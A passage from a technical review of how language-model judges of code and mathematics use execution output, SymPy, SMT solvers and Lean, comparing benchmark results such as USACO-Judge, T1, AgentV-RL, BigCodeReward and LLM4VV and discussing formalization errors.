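Several large models did well on USACO-Judge without running any code. The table compares them with the two best judges that used tools. Costs include only the tokens each judge wrote and are averaged over both benchmarks.

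| Judge | Accuracy, hard USACO-Judge | Counterexample success, hard USACO-Judge | Counterexample success, hard UOJ-Bench | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 90.79% | 91.97% | 77.01% | $0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 82.38% | 87.61% | 67.06% | $1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading only | 82.86% | 70.95% | 38.94% | $0.074 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, untrained tool use | 77.62% | 65.27% | 49.35% | $0.030 |
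| Arbiter | 84.50% | 79.38% | 50.66% | $0.0045 |

GPT-5.5 made about 40% fewer errors than Arbiter on hard programs and wrote a fifth as many tokens. It was also better at finding counterexamples, although it couldn't test them. Arbiter is cheaper, at about one sixty-fifth of GPT-5.5's cost before counting the expense of running the tools.

Whether the larger DeepSeek model or the smaller one with tools was more accurate depended on the difficulty of the programs. On hard programs, the larger Pro model, which only read the code, was about five points more accurate than the smaller Flash model with tools, and the two wrote similar numbers of tokens. On easy programs, Flash with tools was more accurate, at 96.3% compared with Pro's 90.7%. It also scored slightly above GPT-5.5's 94.4% on easy programs, though with 270 programs that difference could be due to chance.

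Judges that only read the code have also improved quickly. On the hard part of UOJ-Bench, the best single-attempt score that Xu, Zhou and colleagues reported in June 2026 was 44.17%, from Gemini-3-pro-preview. GPT-5.5 scored 77.01% in another paper. The two papers' set-ups appear comparable, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.17% in one and 20.07% in the other.

Deng and colleagues report no runs of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 with tools, so their results can't show whether execution would help the strongest judges in the table. It might reduce GPT-5.5's wrong rejections, which are its more common error. GPT-5.5 rejected about 41 of the 210 correct hard programs and accepted only about 17 of the 420 faulty ones. Its wrong rejections are usually based on a specific input, and running the program on that input could show that the suspected failure doesn't occur. But Arbiter could run this check,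 and it still rejected a third of the correct hard programs.

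## How much do computation, solvers and proof checkers help in judging mathematics?

Running Python helps a judge of mathematics catch miscalculations. The measured gain is large for a very small judge and at most a few percentage points for a stronger one. Solvers and proof checkers can establish that a statement is true, but a model first has to translate the problem for them. In one recent measurement, about a third of the translations that the proof checker could process failed a check of whether they preserved the original meaning.

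### Three jobs for a tool

The simplest job is to repeat a calculation. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AMTFV*, give an example in which a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and a model answers that the total is 8c + 6. The judge asks SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to simplify the difference between the true cost and the answer:

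c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6) = c

The difference is not zero, so the answer is wrong. A judge with a reference answer can use the same kind of check to decide whether two formulas are equal, as *CoSineVerifier* (2025) does for scientific questions.

A tool can also search for solutions or try many small cases. Suppose a model solves (x² − 4)(x + 1) = 0 and answers 2 and −1. Substituting them into the equation confirms both, but the answer omits the solution −2. A judge that uses a solver to find all the roots of x² = 4 will find the missing one. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, use this kind of mistake to argue for checking the steps of a solution as well as its result.

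Small cases are weak evidence about a proof, because a true theorem can have an invalid proof. Take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd number n, with this argument:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), and both n − 1 and n + 1 are even, so the product is divisible by 4.
2. One of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3, so the product is also divisible by 6.
3. A number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

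For every odd n that the judge tries, Python will confirm the claim and the divisibility by 4 and by 6. But step 3 is invalid, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. A search through small numbers would find this counterexample immediately, but only if the judge tests the general rule in step 3 rather than the numbers that occur in the proof.

The third job is to check a formalized step. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, step 3 looks like this:

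```lean
theorem step3 (m : ℤ) (h4 : 4 ∣ m) (h6 : 6 ∣ m) : 24 ∣ m
```

Nobody can prove in Lean that every number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, because this is false, but a model can prove the negation by supplying 12 as a counterexample. An SMT solver, a common kind of constraint solver, can also check this step by searching for a number divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. The step is invalid if the solver finds one and valid if it proves that none exists.

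### A Python filter for a very small judge

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (2023) prompted GPT-4 to verify its own answers with code. On the competition problems of MATH, GPT-4 solved 42.2% without a code interpreter and 69.7% with one, and the new prompt raised its accuracy further. These figures measure how often the model solved a problem, so they don't show how much better it became at telling right answers from wrong ones.

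*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) measured the accuracy of the verdicts themselves, using very small models, which make many arithmetic mistakes. In a preliminary test, the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B judged whether sums of three to ten three-digit numbers were correct, where the wrong totals were off by at most 5%. Its accuracy fell sharply as the sums got longer, while a three-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. Letting the smaller model write and run code prevented most of this drop.

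Their full method, T1, judges a solution in two stages. The small model first writes four short Python programs, each of which prints "True" or "False". If none prints "True", T1 rejects the solution. Otherwise the same small model, with separately trained additional weights, reads the solution eight times and gives it an average score. The final score for a solution y to a problem x is

score(x, y) = f(x, y) × r(x, y)

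where f is 0 or 1 depending on the Python check and r is the score from reading. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, had written the examples from which the small model learned both stages.

The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The two error rates and the balanced accuracy follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which also imply that about 27% of the solutions were correct.

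| Llama-3.2-1B as judge | Reading only | With the Python filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | about 18% | about 8% |
| Correct solutions rejected | about 22% | about 26% |
| Balanced accuracy | about 80% | about 83% |

The filter corrected 32% of the reading judge's errors. It more than halved false acceptance and slightly raised false rejection, as expected, because it can overturn the reading judge's acceptances but not its rejections. The reading judge was only about eight percentage points more accurate than always answering "wrong", which would have been 73% accurate.

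Kang and colleagues prove that rejecting more wrong answers improves best-of-n selection, provided that the judge accepts correct answers as often as before. With the filter, the judge accepted correct answers slightly less often, but the benefit of rejecting more wrong ones outweighed this loss. The share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 62% to 77%.

The filter also needs little extra computation. Reading a solution took about 4,400 tokens, and writing the code added about 600, or 14%. When Kang and colleagues adjusted their selection results for this extra computation, the filter still helped. The one-billion-parameter reading judge with the filter selected better answers than an eight-billion-parameter judge that only read. The comparison doesn't include a second trained filter that reads instead of running code.

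When Llama-3.2-1B chose among 64 solutions, the filter raised accuracy at difficulty levels 2 to 4 but lowered it at level 5, the hardest. It raised accuracy in algebra, number theory and counting but lowered it in geometry, probably because code based on a solution can expose arithmetic errors but repeats a wrong equation or a misread diagram. Using a larger model to write the code made little difference. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters agreed with GPT-4o-mini's code-based verdicts 77%, 80% and 79% of the time.

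### Checking a solution forwards and backwards

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a more elaborate judge from Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model with four billion parameters. The model checks every solution in two roles. As the forward agent, it starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. As the backward agent, it starts from the final answer and works back to the problem, looking for conditions the answer violates or cases the solution leaves out.

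Both agents plan which steps to check, check them one at a time, and then give a verdict. While checking, an agent may run Python up to three times. For best-of-n selection, the system averages the two agents' confidence that each solution is correct and keeps the solution with the highest average.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 example judgments with correct verdicts, then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more items. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It did not depend on whether the code ran, unlike the reward for TIR-Judge, the trained judge described earlier.

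In the test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and all judges received the same solutions. The table shows the share of problems for which the judge chose a correct solution from among 32, 64 or 128. Gaokao2023 consists of problems from the Chinese university entrance examination.

| Judge | MATH500, 32 | 64 | 128 | Gaokao2023, 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reading only | 70.6% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 52.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
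| Trained method without Python | 73.2% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| Trained method with Python | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Python added 0.2 to 1.6 points on MATH500 and 0.5 to 2.6 on Gaokao2023. The largest gain on MATH500 is eight problems out of 500, with a 95% interval of about ±5 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Scores were higher with Python in all six comparisons, but these used overlapping pools of solutions, so they aren't six separate confirmations. With 128 solutions, most of the total improvement over Qwen3-4B came from the training and the structured checking, which also used more computation. The complete system wrote about 8,300 tokens per judgment, compared with 2,600 for Qwen3-4B.

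The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is instead measured against Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a reward model that outputs a score without writing any reasoning and reached 53.8% on MATH500. Qwen3-4B was already 18.6 points better than that model before the new training.

The whole method may help more on harder problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it chose a correct solution for 16, compared with 11 for Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison without Python, and a difference of five problems is too small to draw firm conclusions. On GSM8K's easy problems, the method reached 93.3%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reading-only judge that scores each step, reached 95.4%.

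About 88% of the judge's Python calls succeeded when its final verdict was correct, and 87% when it was wrong, so failed calls do not explain its remaining errors. At least half of the wrong verdicts came from runs in which the judge never called Python. Some of those problems may have contained nothing useful to compute, and in others the judge may have overlooked a check it could have made.

These small gains are consistent with the mostly modest ones from untrained tool use in mathematics. The judge in *GenPRM* (2025) analyses each step in words, writes code to check it and sees the output before giving a verdict. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) provides a cleaner test of training with code, using questions about tables. It compares this kind of judge with one trained on the same data without the code. The judge with code was more accurate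 on both answers and individual steps. But table questions often ask for counts, totals and comparisons with a threshold, which Python handles well, so the gain may be smaller in other areas of mathematics.

### When checking leads to a new answer

Several recent systems use a tool to check an answer and then let the model correct it. In *AMTFV*, the judge states the variables, the expression and the result it needs, and another agent turns this request into a call to a suitable tool. AGPV, a newer system by Zou and colleagues, splits a solution into claims and checks them in order. It stops at the first claim that fails and has the model redo the solution from there. If the problem asks for all solutions, AGPV adds a claim that none is missing.

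AGPV averaged 63.8% accuracy across five sets of hard problems and four models, compared with 50.3% for the best competing method. Accuracy here is the share of problems that end with a correct answer, which can rise even if the verdicts don't improve. Wrongly rejecting a correct solution does no harm if the model arrives at the same answer again, and a vague objection to a wrong solution may be enough to prompt a better attempt. Zou and colleagues also prove that AGPV accepts only correct and complete solutions if the claims cover everything that matters and each check is reliable. A language model chooses the claims, so neither condition is certain to hold.

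*Grading the Graders* (2026) shows that a system with a reliable checking tool can still do worse than a model working alone. In its experiment, a model split problems into parts, solved them and checked the results with a SymPy program that had passed all 42 of its tests. This system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 each time. The errors came mainly from how the model divided the problems, which the checking program could not fix. The experiment used only 20 problems, all within the model's reach, so it is weak evidence about hard mathematics, but the result matches the losses on easy programs reported earlier.

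### Checking steps with solvers and Lean

Proof checkers have a major advantage over Python tests because an accepted proof covers all cases, not just those someone tried. An early system, *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024) by Zhou and colleagues, used the proof assistant Isabelle. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model translated the problem and several candidate solutions into Isabelle, and the system discarded the solutions that failed the check and combined the answers of the rest.

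Later work mostly uses Lean. *FANS* (2025) turns each candidate answer into a Lean statement and has a specialized model try to prove it, so it checks the answer rather than the reasoning behind it. *Safe* (2025) checks the reasoning step by step. For example, if a solution transforms one inequality into another, the system tries to prove the second from the first. Its prompt lets the model exempt steps that need no checking or that Lean may be unable to handle. A solution can therefore pass every check and still contain an error in an exempted step.

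SMT solvers can also check steps, but which mistakes they detect depends on what the judge asks them. The system in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) requires that all claims made so far can be true together. This detects contradictions, but it doesn't show that each claim follows from the earlier ones. For example, x² = 4 and x = 2 can both be true, although the second doesn't follow from the first. To detect that mistake, the judge has to ask for a value other than 2 that satisfies x² = 4, and the solver will return −2.

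For competition mathematics, finding a proof is no longer the main obstacle once a correct formal statement exists. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents EasyProver, which proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from a university competition. Even so, a judge should not reject an answer just because a proof attempt failed. The attempt may fail because the statement is false, the proof is too hard to find, or the translation into formal language is wrong. A proof of the statement's negation is much stronger evidence against the answer.

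Advanced mathematics is harder to formalize. Two agents that could use Lean completed 62% and 64% of the 341 tasks in *AutoformBench* (2026). Gaps in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, are another limit. *FormalProofBench* (2026) had to limit its graduate-level problems to those whose concepts Mathlib already contains. A judge that has to define a missing concept itself may define it wrongly.

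### When Lean proves the wrong statement

The most serious tool error in this kind of judging is a faulty formalization. Suppose the problem asks for all real numbers with x² = 4, and a model answers that 2 is the only one. These are two possible translations of the answer:

```lean
theorem faithful (x : ℝ) : x^2 = 4 ↔ x = 2
theorem faulty (x : ℝ) : x = 2 → x^2 = 4
```

The first translation is false, because −2 is also a solution. The second only states that 2 is a solution, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A judge that relies on the second translation will accept a wrong answer that appears to be formally proved. The same can happen with the invalid proof about n³ − n. If the judge formalizes step 3 as "24 divides n³ − n for every odd n", Lean will accept a correct proof of that claim, and the invalid argument will appear sound.

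Lean's compiler can't detect such translation mistakes. *Sage* (2026) lists several kinds, including missing conditions, placeholder definitions that make a statement empty, and statements that reveal the answer. *FormalRx* (2026) divides formalization errors into 28 categories. In an example from *Fyan* (2026), the translation of an exercise left out the condition that a region is connected, which made the statement false. A judge using that translation could reject a correct solution.

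Measured error rates vary with the material and with who wrote the translation:

| Translations | Share with the wrong meaning |
|---|---|
| Written by people, in miniF2F (mostly competition problems) | 16.4% |
| Written by people, in ProofNet (university mathematics) | 38.5% |
| Written by the model ReForm, miniF2F | 13.9% |
| Written by the model ReForm, ProofNet | 30.6% |

All four figures come from human reviews reported in *ReForm* (2025). They show that even specialists often write formal statements that don't match the original problem, so a formal benchmark can contain wrong labels.

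*Beyond Compilation* (2026) distinguishes statements that compile from those that also have the right meaning. Of the statements its translation agent wrote, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and passed a language model's check of their meaning, so about 34% of the compiled statements failed the check. Human reviewers attributed most of these failures, about 27% of the compiled statements, to translation errors and the rest to an overly strict check.

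With feedback from Lean, more statements compiled and more had the right meaning, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled still had the wrong meaning. An agent revising a statement can get rid of the error messages by simplifying the problem. Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes. For two models released after the one that checked the translations, only 4 of 54 rejected statements contained translation errors.

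One way to catch faulty translations is to have another model compare them with the original. *JURY-RL* (2026) does this before searching for a proof. A common alternative is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare the two texts, but as *FormalRx* points out, the second translation can hide an error in the first. According to *Fyan*, a false alarm from the check leads to one more attempt at translation, whereas a missed error affects every later proof that uses the statement.

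Training can also make a model better at using a solver. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve problems by writing constraints for the SMT solver Z3. Its accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, while its average number of solver calls fell from 4.1 to 2.5. The model was solving problems rather than judging answers. Ganguly and colleagues also note that these results do not guarantee that the constraints are faithful, so they assess the constraints' quality separately.

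### Accuracy once failed translations count

A formal judge can be almost perfect on the items it translates correctly and still be only slightly better than a reading judge overall. Let f be the share of items with a faithful translation and u the share with an unfaithful one that still compiles. The judge has to read the remaining items. Its overall accuracy is

accuracy = f × A_f + u × A_u + (1 − f − u) × A_r

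where A_f, A_u and A_r are the accuracies on the three groups.

The rates from *Beyond Compilation* give f = 57.7% and u = 29.5%. Suppose that the prover settles every statement it receives, that its verdicts are always right for faithful translations and right half the time for unfaithful ones, and that a reading judge is 80% accurate. The result then depends mainly on how the system handles failed translations:

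| What the system does | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts every item without a faithful translation as an error | 57.7% |
| Trusts every translation that compiles and reads the other items | 82.7% |
| Detects every unfaithful translation and reads those items too | 91.5% |

In this example, a proof checker that never makes a mistake adds only 2.7 points to the reading judge's accuracy unless the system can recognize bad translations. The real figures would differ, because provers don't settle every statement and items that are hard to formalize are probably also hard to judge by reading. A paper that gives accuracy only for successfully formalized items may therefore be reporting on the easier ones.

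### Grading complete proofs

Judges of complete proofs have the most to gain from better checking. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected an invalid proof and correctly explained the error only 55.8% of the time. The smaller model gpt-oss-120b accepted more than 95% of the valid proofs but rejected and correctly explained only 32% of the invalid ones. Scores based on the verdict alone were higher, because models sometimes reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason.

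No published experiment appears to compare how well the same model judges the same olympiad or research-level proofs with and without Python, a solver or Lean. Such an experiment could use IMO-GradingBench, the dataset used in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which contains 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems with expert grades from 0 to 7. The results on final answers don't show how much these tools help in judging proofs, because a proof can have an unjustified step or a missing case even when every number in it is right.

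Lean can also help train a judge that doesn't use it while grading. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to produce training data by having a model write a Lean proof and explain every line in ordinary language. Lean's results then provide labels for the ordinary-language steps. A proof counts as correct only if Lean accepts it and the explanation matches the formal argument. A judge trained on these labels can grade a new proof by reading it, without translating it into Lean. But if an explanation claims more than its Lean line proves and the matching check misses this, the judge will learn to accept an unsupported step.

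## Do judges make correct use of execution output that is handed to them?

Most judges become more accurate when they receive execution output, but they don't make full use of it. In the largest comparison, 13 of 15 models improved and two became much worse. In an older experiment, a judge accepted many faulty programs even though its prompt contained the error messages from their failed runs.

A judge that is given execution output avoids some of the mistakes that may explain why judges lose accuracy when they use tools without training. Its remaining errors come from misreading the output or from the output being inconclusive.

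### Logs and screenshots

In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website where people compare programs written by two anonymous models. The site runs both programs and shows the results side by side. Before voting, people can click through a web page or game, edit the code and run it again. The 4,731 votes that remained after filtering became BigCodeReward, a benchmark for judges.

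Each judge gets the user's requests and the two models' final responses, then decides which response is better or declares a tie. Zhuo and colleagues tested every judge with and without the execution results, which can include text logs and screenshots of web pages, applications or plots. Each comparison therefore uses the same model and items, although the prompts with results were longer. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 15 judges, first without the results and then with them.

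| Judge | All topics | Share of errors recovered | Problem solving only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% → 63.8% | 20% | 43.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% → 66.2% | 18% | 52.2% → 63.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 56.7% → 62.3% | 13% | 52.0% → 57.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 59.7% → 64.1% | 11% | 57.3% → 64.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% → 46.2% | 4% | 39.3% → 38.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% → 48.0% | −18% | 52.9% → 57.8% |
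| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% → 46.8% | −25% | 50.7% → 54.5% |

Random choice among three verdicts would score 33%. The median change across all 15 judges was a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The 95% interval around each difference is about ±2 points, assuming the two scores are independent, so chance can't explain most of the gains. The three smallest gains, between 1.7 and 2.2 points, are less certain.

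The labels in BigCodeReward are preferences from people who had seen the programs run, which favours judges that see the same output. If voters chose a photo gallery because it looked better in the browser, a judge with a screenshot can see part of what they based their choice on, while a reading-only judge has only the code. Supplied output could therefore raise agreement with the voters without helping a judge find errors. The voters also had evidence that no judge received, because a screenshot of a page's initial state doesn't show that a button does nothing.

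The 13 judges that improved overall gained an average of 6.8 points on problem-solving tasks, which involve logic and algorithms and are the closest to contest programs. They gained 5.4 points on games and 3.4 on web design. Only diagrams had a clearly larger gain, at 13.7 points. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains on problem solving as smaller, which these figures from their own table don't support. Much of the improvement on problem solving may come from logs, which can make it obvious that a program crashed or printed nothing.

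Both InternVL3 models also improved on problem solving. Their losses came from other topics, especially web design (down 17 and 13 points) and creative coding (down 21 and 19). Algorithms mostly output text, whereas web pages and artwork require screenshots, so these models may read logs well enough but have trouble with the images. Supplying the logs without the screenshots could test this.

### Compiler messages

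In *LLM4VV*, Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024) gave compiler and runtime messages to a judge, DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but the published counts let us estimate how often it disregarded those messages.

Sollenberger and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether files were valid tests for compilers that support OpenACC or OpenMP. Both are systems of annotations that tell a compiler which parts of a program to run in parallel. The researchers left half of the human-written files unchanged and damaged the rest, for example by deleting a bracket or using an undeclared variable, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%.

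| | OpenACC, reading only | OpenACC, with output | OpenMP, reading only | OpenMP, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.6% | 79.0% | 40.6% | 76.0% |
| Damaged files accepted | 75% | 34% | 58% | 41% |
| Valid files rejected | 12% | 8% | 61% | 7% |

These gains are large, but part of the improvement may come from other changes, since only the model stayed the same. The reading-only judge assessed 1,335 OpenACC and 431 OpenMP files, while the judge with output assessed newly assembled sets of 1,782 OpenACC and 296 OpenMP files. The reading-only judge was instructed to give a brief summary before its verdict, and the judge with output was instructed to think step by step.

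The output helped most when the damage caused an error message. Accuracy rose from 12% to 76% on OpenACC files with a missing bracket, and from 15% to 85% on those with an undeclared variable. It rose only from 12% to 15% on files missing the last block of code. Most of these files still compiled and ran without an error, so their output was accurate but didn't show that anything was missing. They may have run without an error because the missing block was the part that checked the result.

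### Failed runs that the judge disregarded

Sollenberger and colleagues also evaluated a pipeline that rejects a file if it doesn't compile or exits with an error, and otherwise uses the judge's verdict. The judge had assessed every file, including those the pipeline rejected without using its verdict. Subtracting the judge's correct rejections from the pipeline's therefore gives the number of damaged files that the judge accepted even though they didn't compile or exited with an error.

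Of the 891 damaged OpenACC files, 142 were of this kind, and they made up 47% of the judge's false acceptances. For OpenMP, the figures were 50 of 148 damaged files and 83% of false acceptances. The judge's prompt contained the source code, the compiler's return code and error messages, and the results of any run. In the clearest example, the judge still declared 35 of the 146 OpenACC files with a missing bracket valid, although all 35 had failed to compile or run. The counts don't show whether the judge overlooked the error messages or dismissed them.

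On OpenMP, the automatic rule raised accuracy from 76.0% to 92.6%, removing 69% of the judge's remaining errors. On OpenACC, it raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 80.5%, because it also rejected 115 valid files that the judge had accepted. A valid compiler test can fail because the compiler lacks a feature it uses or has the fault it is meant to find. Sollenberger and colleagues limited the OpenMP files to features their compiler fully supported, but mention no such filter for OpenACC.

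Of the 257 failed OpenACC files that the judge accepted, 115 were valid. The judge may have accepted them without interpreting the failures correctly, since it accepted 92% of all valid OpenACC files. But these 115 files show that automatically rejecting every program that fails is safe only if the program itself is the only likely cause of failure.

### Training on execution results

Developers can also train a judge on execution results that it won't have when it judges new programs, as they did with RankEF in 2024. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared RankEF with four newer small models trained only to predict whether a program was correct. All five judges were trained on the same 19,484 Java programs and tested on 5,641 others. No judge ran code or saw output during the test.

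| Judge | Parameters | Trained on execution results | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankEF | 0.77 billion | Yes | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0.5 billion | No | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3 billion | No | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 4 billion | No | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 3 billion | No | 0.57 |

The newer judges were also better at best-of-n selection. When five small models each wrote ten programs per task, random choice picked a correct program for 33.8% of tasks on average. RankEF did so for 40.2%, and the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge for 46.4%. The half-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which is closer to RankEF in size, was only 0.3 to 1.6 points better.

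These comparisons show that a newer small model can outperform RankEF without using execution results. They don't show that execution results are useless in training, because RankEF is built on CodeT5+, which has a different architecture and was pretrained on different data. Training with execution results may have helped RankEF, but not enough to make up for a weaker base model.

Crupi and colleagues also ran a more direct test by training the same four newer models with and without execution results. With results, the models learned to write a short explanation along with each verdict. For a faulty program, the explanation gave either a test's expected output or the type and line of the error. This brought no significant benefit, possibly because the correct-or-wrong labels already came from running the tests, so the explanations added little. The result doesn't apply to judges that are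 given execution output, because a judge that has to predict what a run would produce has no new evidence about the program.

### Execution traces

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether adding execution traces to a judge's prompt improves its verdicts on correctness. The controlled tests of traces concern repairing programs, writing them and predicting their output.

In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repair faulty programs. One prompt contained the program, a failing test and the error message, and the other added an execution trace. In one example, a search function should return 6 but returns nothing. The trace shows that the function defines a helper and then ends without calling it, which the error message doesn't show.

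The table gives the share of attempted repairs that passed all tests, first without and then with the trace.

| Programs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Student programs in Python (Refactory) | 52.5% → 50.9% | 79.1% → 73.7% |
| Java programs with inserted faults (HumanEval-Java) | 38.0% → 33.4% | 49.3% → 51.1% |
| Contest-style programs in Python (RunBugRun) | 46.5% → 44.5% | 52.9% → 55.8% |

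Traces helped in two of the six comparisons, both with GPT-4. Each comparison has 559 to 634 attempts, so most of the differences are within sampling error.

Long traces seemed to be less useful. Failed repairs had longer traces than successful ones on the Java and contest-style programs, but shorter ones on the student programs. Length may not have caused the failures, because programs with long traces may also be harder to repair. Some traces had more than 10,000 entries, and Haque and colleagues cut off prompts after 200 lines, which could have removed the step where the error occurred.

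Of the several trace formats tested, the most consistent was a trace shortened by a GPT-4 model before the repair. It produced the highest share of correct repairs in three of the six comparisons and the second highest in the other three. However, GPT-3.5 was working from a stronger model's summary, which might have included hints about the fault as well as a shorter trace.

In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of seven to nine billion parameters without execution traces and with traces in each of several formats. The formats included comments next to each line of code, separate lists of variable values, and descriptions of the run in ordinary language. No format was consistently best. For repair, only the ordinary-language descriptions beat training without traces, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. One version of these descriptions also made the models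 better at predicting a program's output, by 1.5 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 4.0 points for Llama-3.1. With 800 test items, even a four-point gain could be due to chance.

These results are weak evidence about judging, because a judge has to determine whether a program is wrong. In a repair task, the program is already known to be wrong, and the failing test usually shows what the program should have returned.

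### Mistrust of correct output

*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested how models weigh supplied output against other evidence, using 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and waves. For each program, a model received the code, the governing equation, a plain-language description, and a table of numbers from running the simulation. Either all four agreed or exactly one was wrong, and the model had to identify which one, if any, was wrong.

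Eight open models reported a disagreement in 47% of the cases where there was none. When one item was wrong, they noticed a disagreement most often if the wrong item was the output of a faulty simulation (88%) and least often if it was the code (63%).

The models also blamed correct output from the run more often than they blamed other correct items. They blamed the output in 21% of cases when the code was wrong and 15% when the description was wrong, compared with 1% to 9% for each of the other correct items. The form of the output may have contributed, because the tables covered only ten points in time and gave no units or time steps, which made them hard to compare with an equation.

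Replacing meaningful variable names in the code with placeholders made the models worse at this task, even when the error was in another item. They were 7.9 points less likely to identify the output of a faulty simulation, although that output hadn't changed.

### The same models before and after running a simulation

In a second experiment, Berman and colleagues asked two Gemini models whether a simulation was physically valid, first from the code alone and then after running it. The models chose what to run, so they weren't simply handed the output. But the comparison uses the same models and the same 256 scripts, half of them faulty, and all the faulty ones run without crashing. After its first verdict, a model could take up to six actions, such as changing the simulation or analysing its results, before confirming or revising the verdict.

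Accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash with high reasoning was already 93% accurate from the code alone and gained 1.9 points, which eliminated about a quarter of its remaining errors. These gains include the effects of a second look and extra computation. Berman and colleagues don't report a control in which the model rereads the code without running anything.

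Misleading comments still affected the weakest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, after it ran the scripts. When the comments came from a different kind of simulation, it recognized only 25% of the valid scripts after running them. Across all scripts, it rated a faulty simulation above its correct counterpart in 12% of pairs before execution and 13% afterwards. With extended reasoning, the model's error rate fell from 15% before execution to 6% afterwards.

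### Wrong conclusions from real runs

Even a strong model can trust a result that doesn't support its verdict. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a high level of reasoning, judged a simulation of the wave equation that contained a spurious force. The model missed the force when it read the code. It then compared saved values from a run with the values it expected, found that they agreed within a small tolerance, and declared the simulation valid. But this comparison wasn't independent of the faulty code. Since the force violated a conservation law, checking whether the conserved quantity stayed constant might have exposed the fault.

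A judge can also blame a program for an error in the judge's own test. In preliminary experiments by Berman and colleagues, a model rewrote a simulation to examine it, introduced a defect, and then reported that defect as a fault in the original. They changed the system to show the original code again before the final verdict, but don't report how often the mistake occurred. The trained judge described earlier made a similar mistake when its search pattern missed list items in bold and it gave the answer the lowest score. Supplying the output prevents the judge from making such errors, but the people who supply it can still make mistakes in their test setup. No one seems to have directly measured how often judges blame a program for those mistakes.

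Another error is to identify a failing program but attribute the failure to the wrong part of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, judged a simulation of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. To update each cell of the grid, the program should subtract what flows out from what flows in, but the faulty version did the reverse. The model ran the simulation, found that some values had become NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), and correctly judged the simulation invalid. But it attributed the failure to the formula for the speed of a shock wave, which was identical in the correct version, and did not mention the reversed subtraction.

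Verdict accuracy counts this as a success. To measure how often it happens, Berman and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the explanations for correctly rejected simulations. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every real defect in 31% of its explanations and made a false claim about the code in 21%. Gemini 3.7 Flash always found at least one real defect and made false claims in less than 5%. It found the reversed subtraction by reading the code, then ran the simulation to find the step at which the values grew without limit. An expert who graded 20 of the explanations agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on at least 18 for each measure.

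## When do a judge's own tests lead it to the wrong verdict?

Generated tests mislead a judge in two main ways. They can miss the fault in a wrong program, so the judge accepts the program, or they can contain a wrong expected output, so the judge rejects a correct program. Adding tests makes wrong acceptances rarer, but it makes wrong rejections more common if the judge accepts only programs that pass every test.

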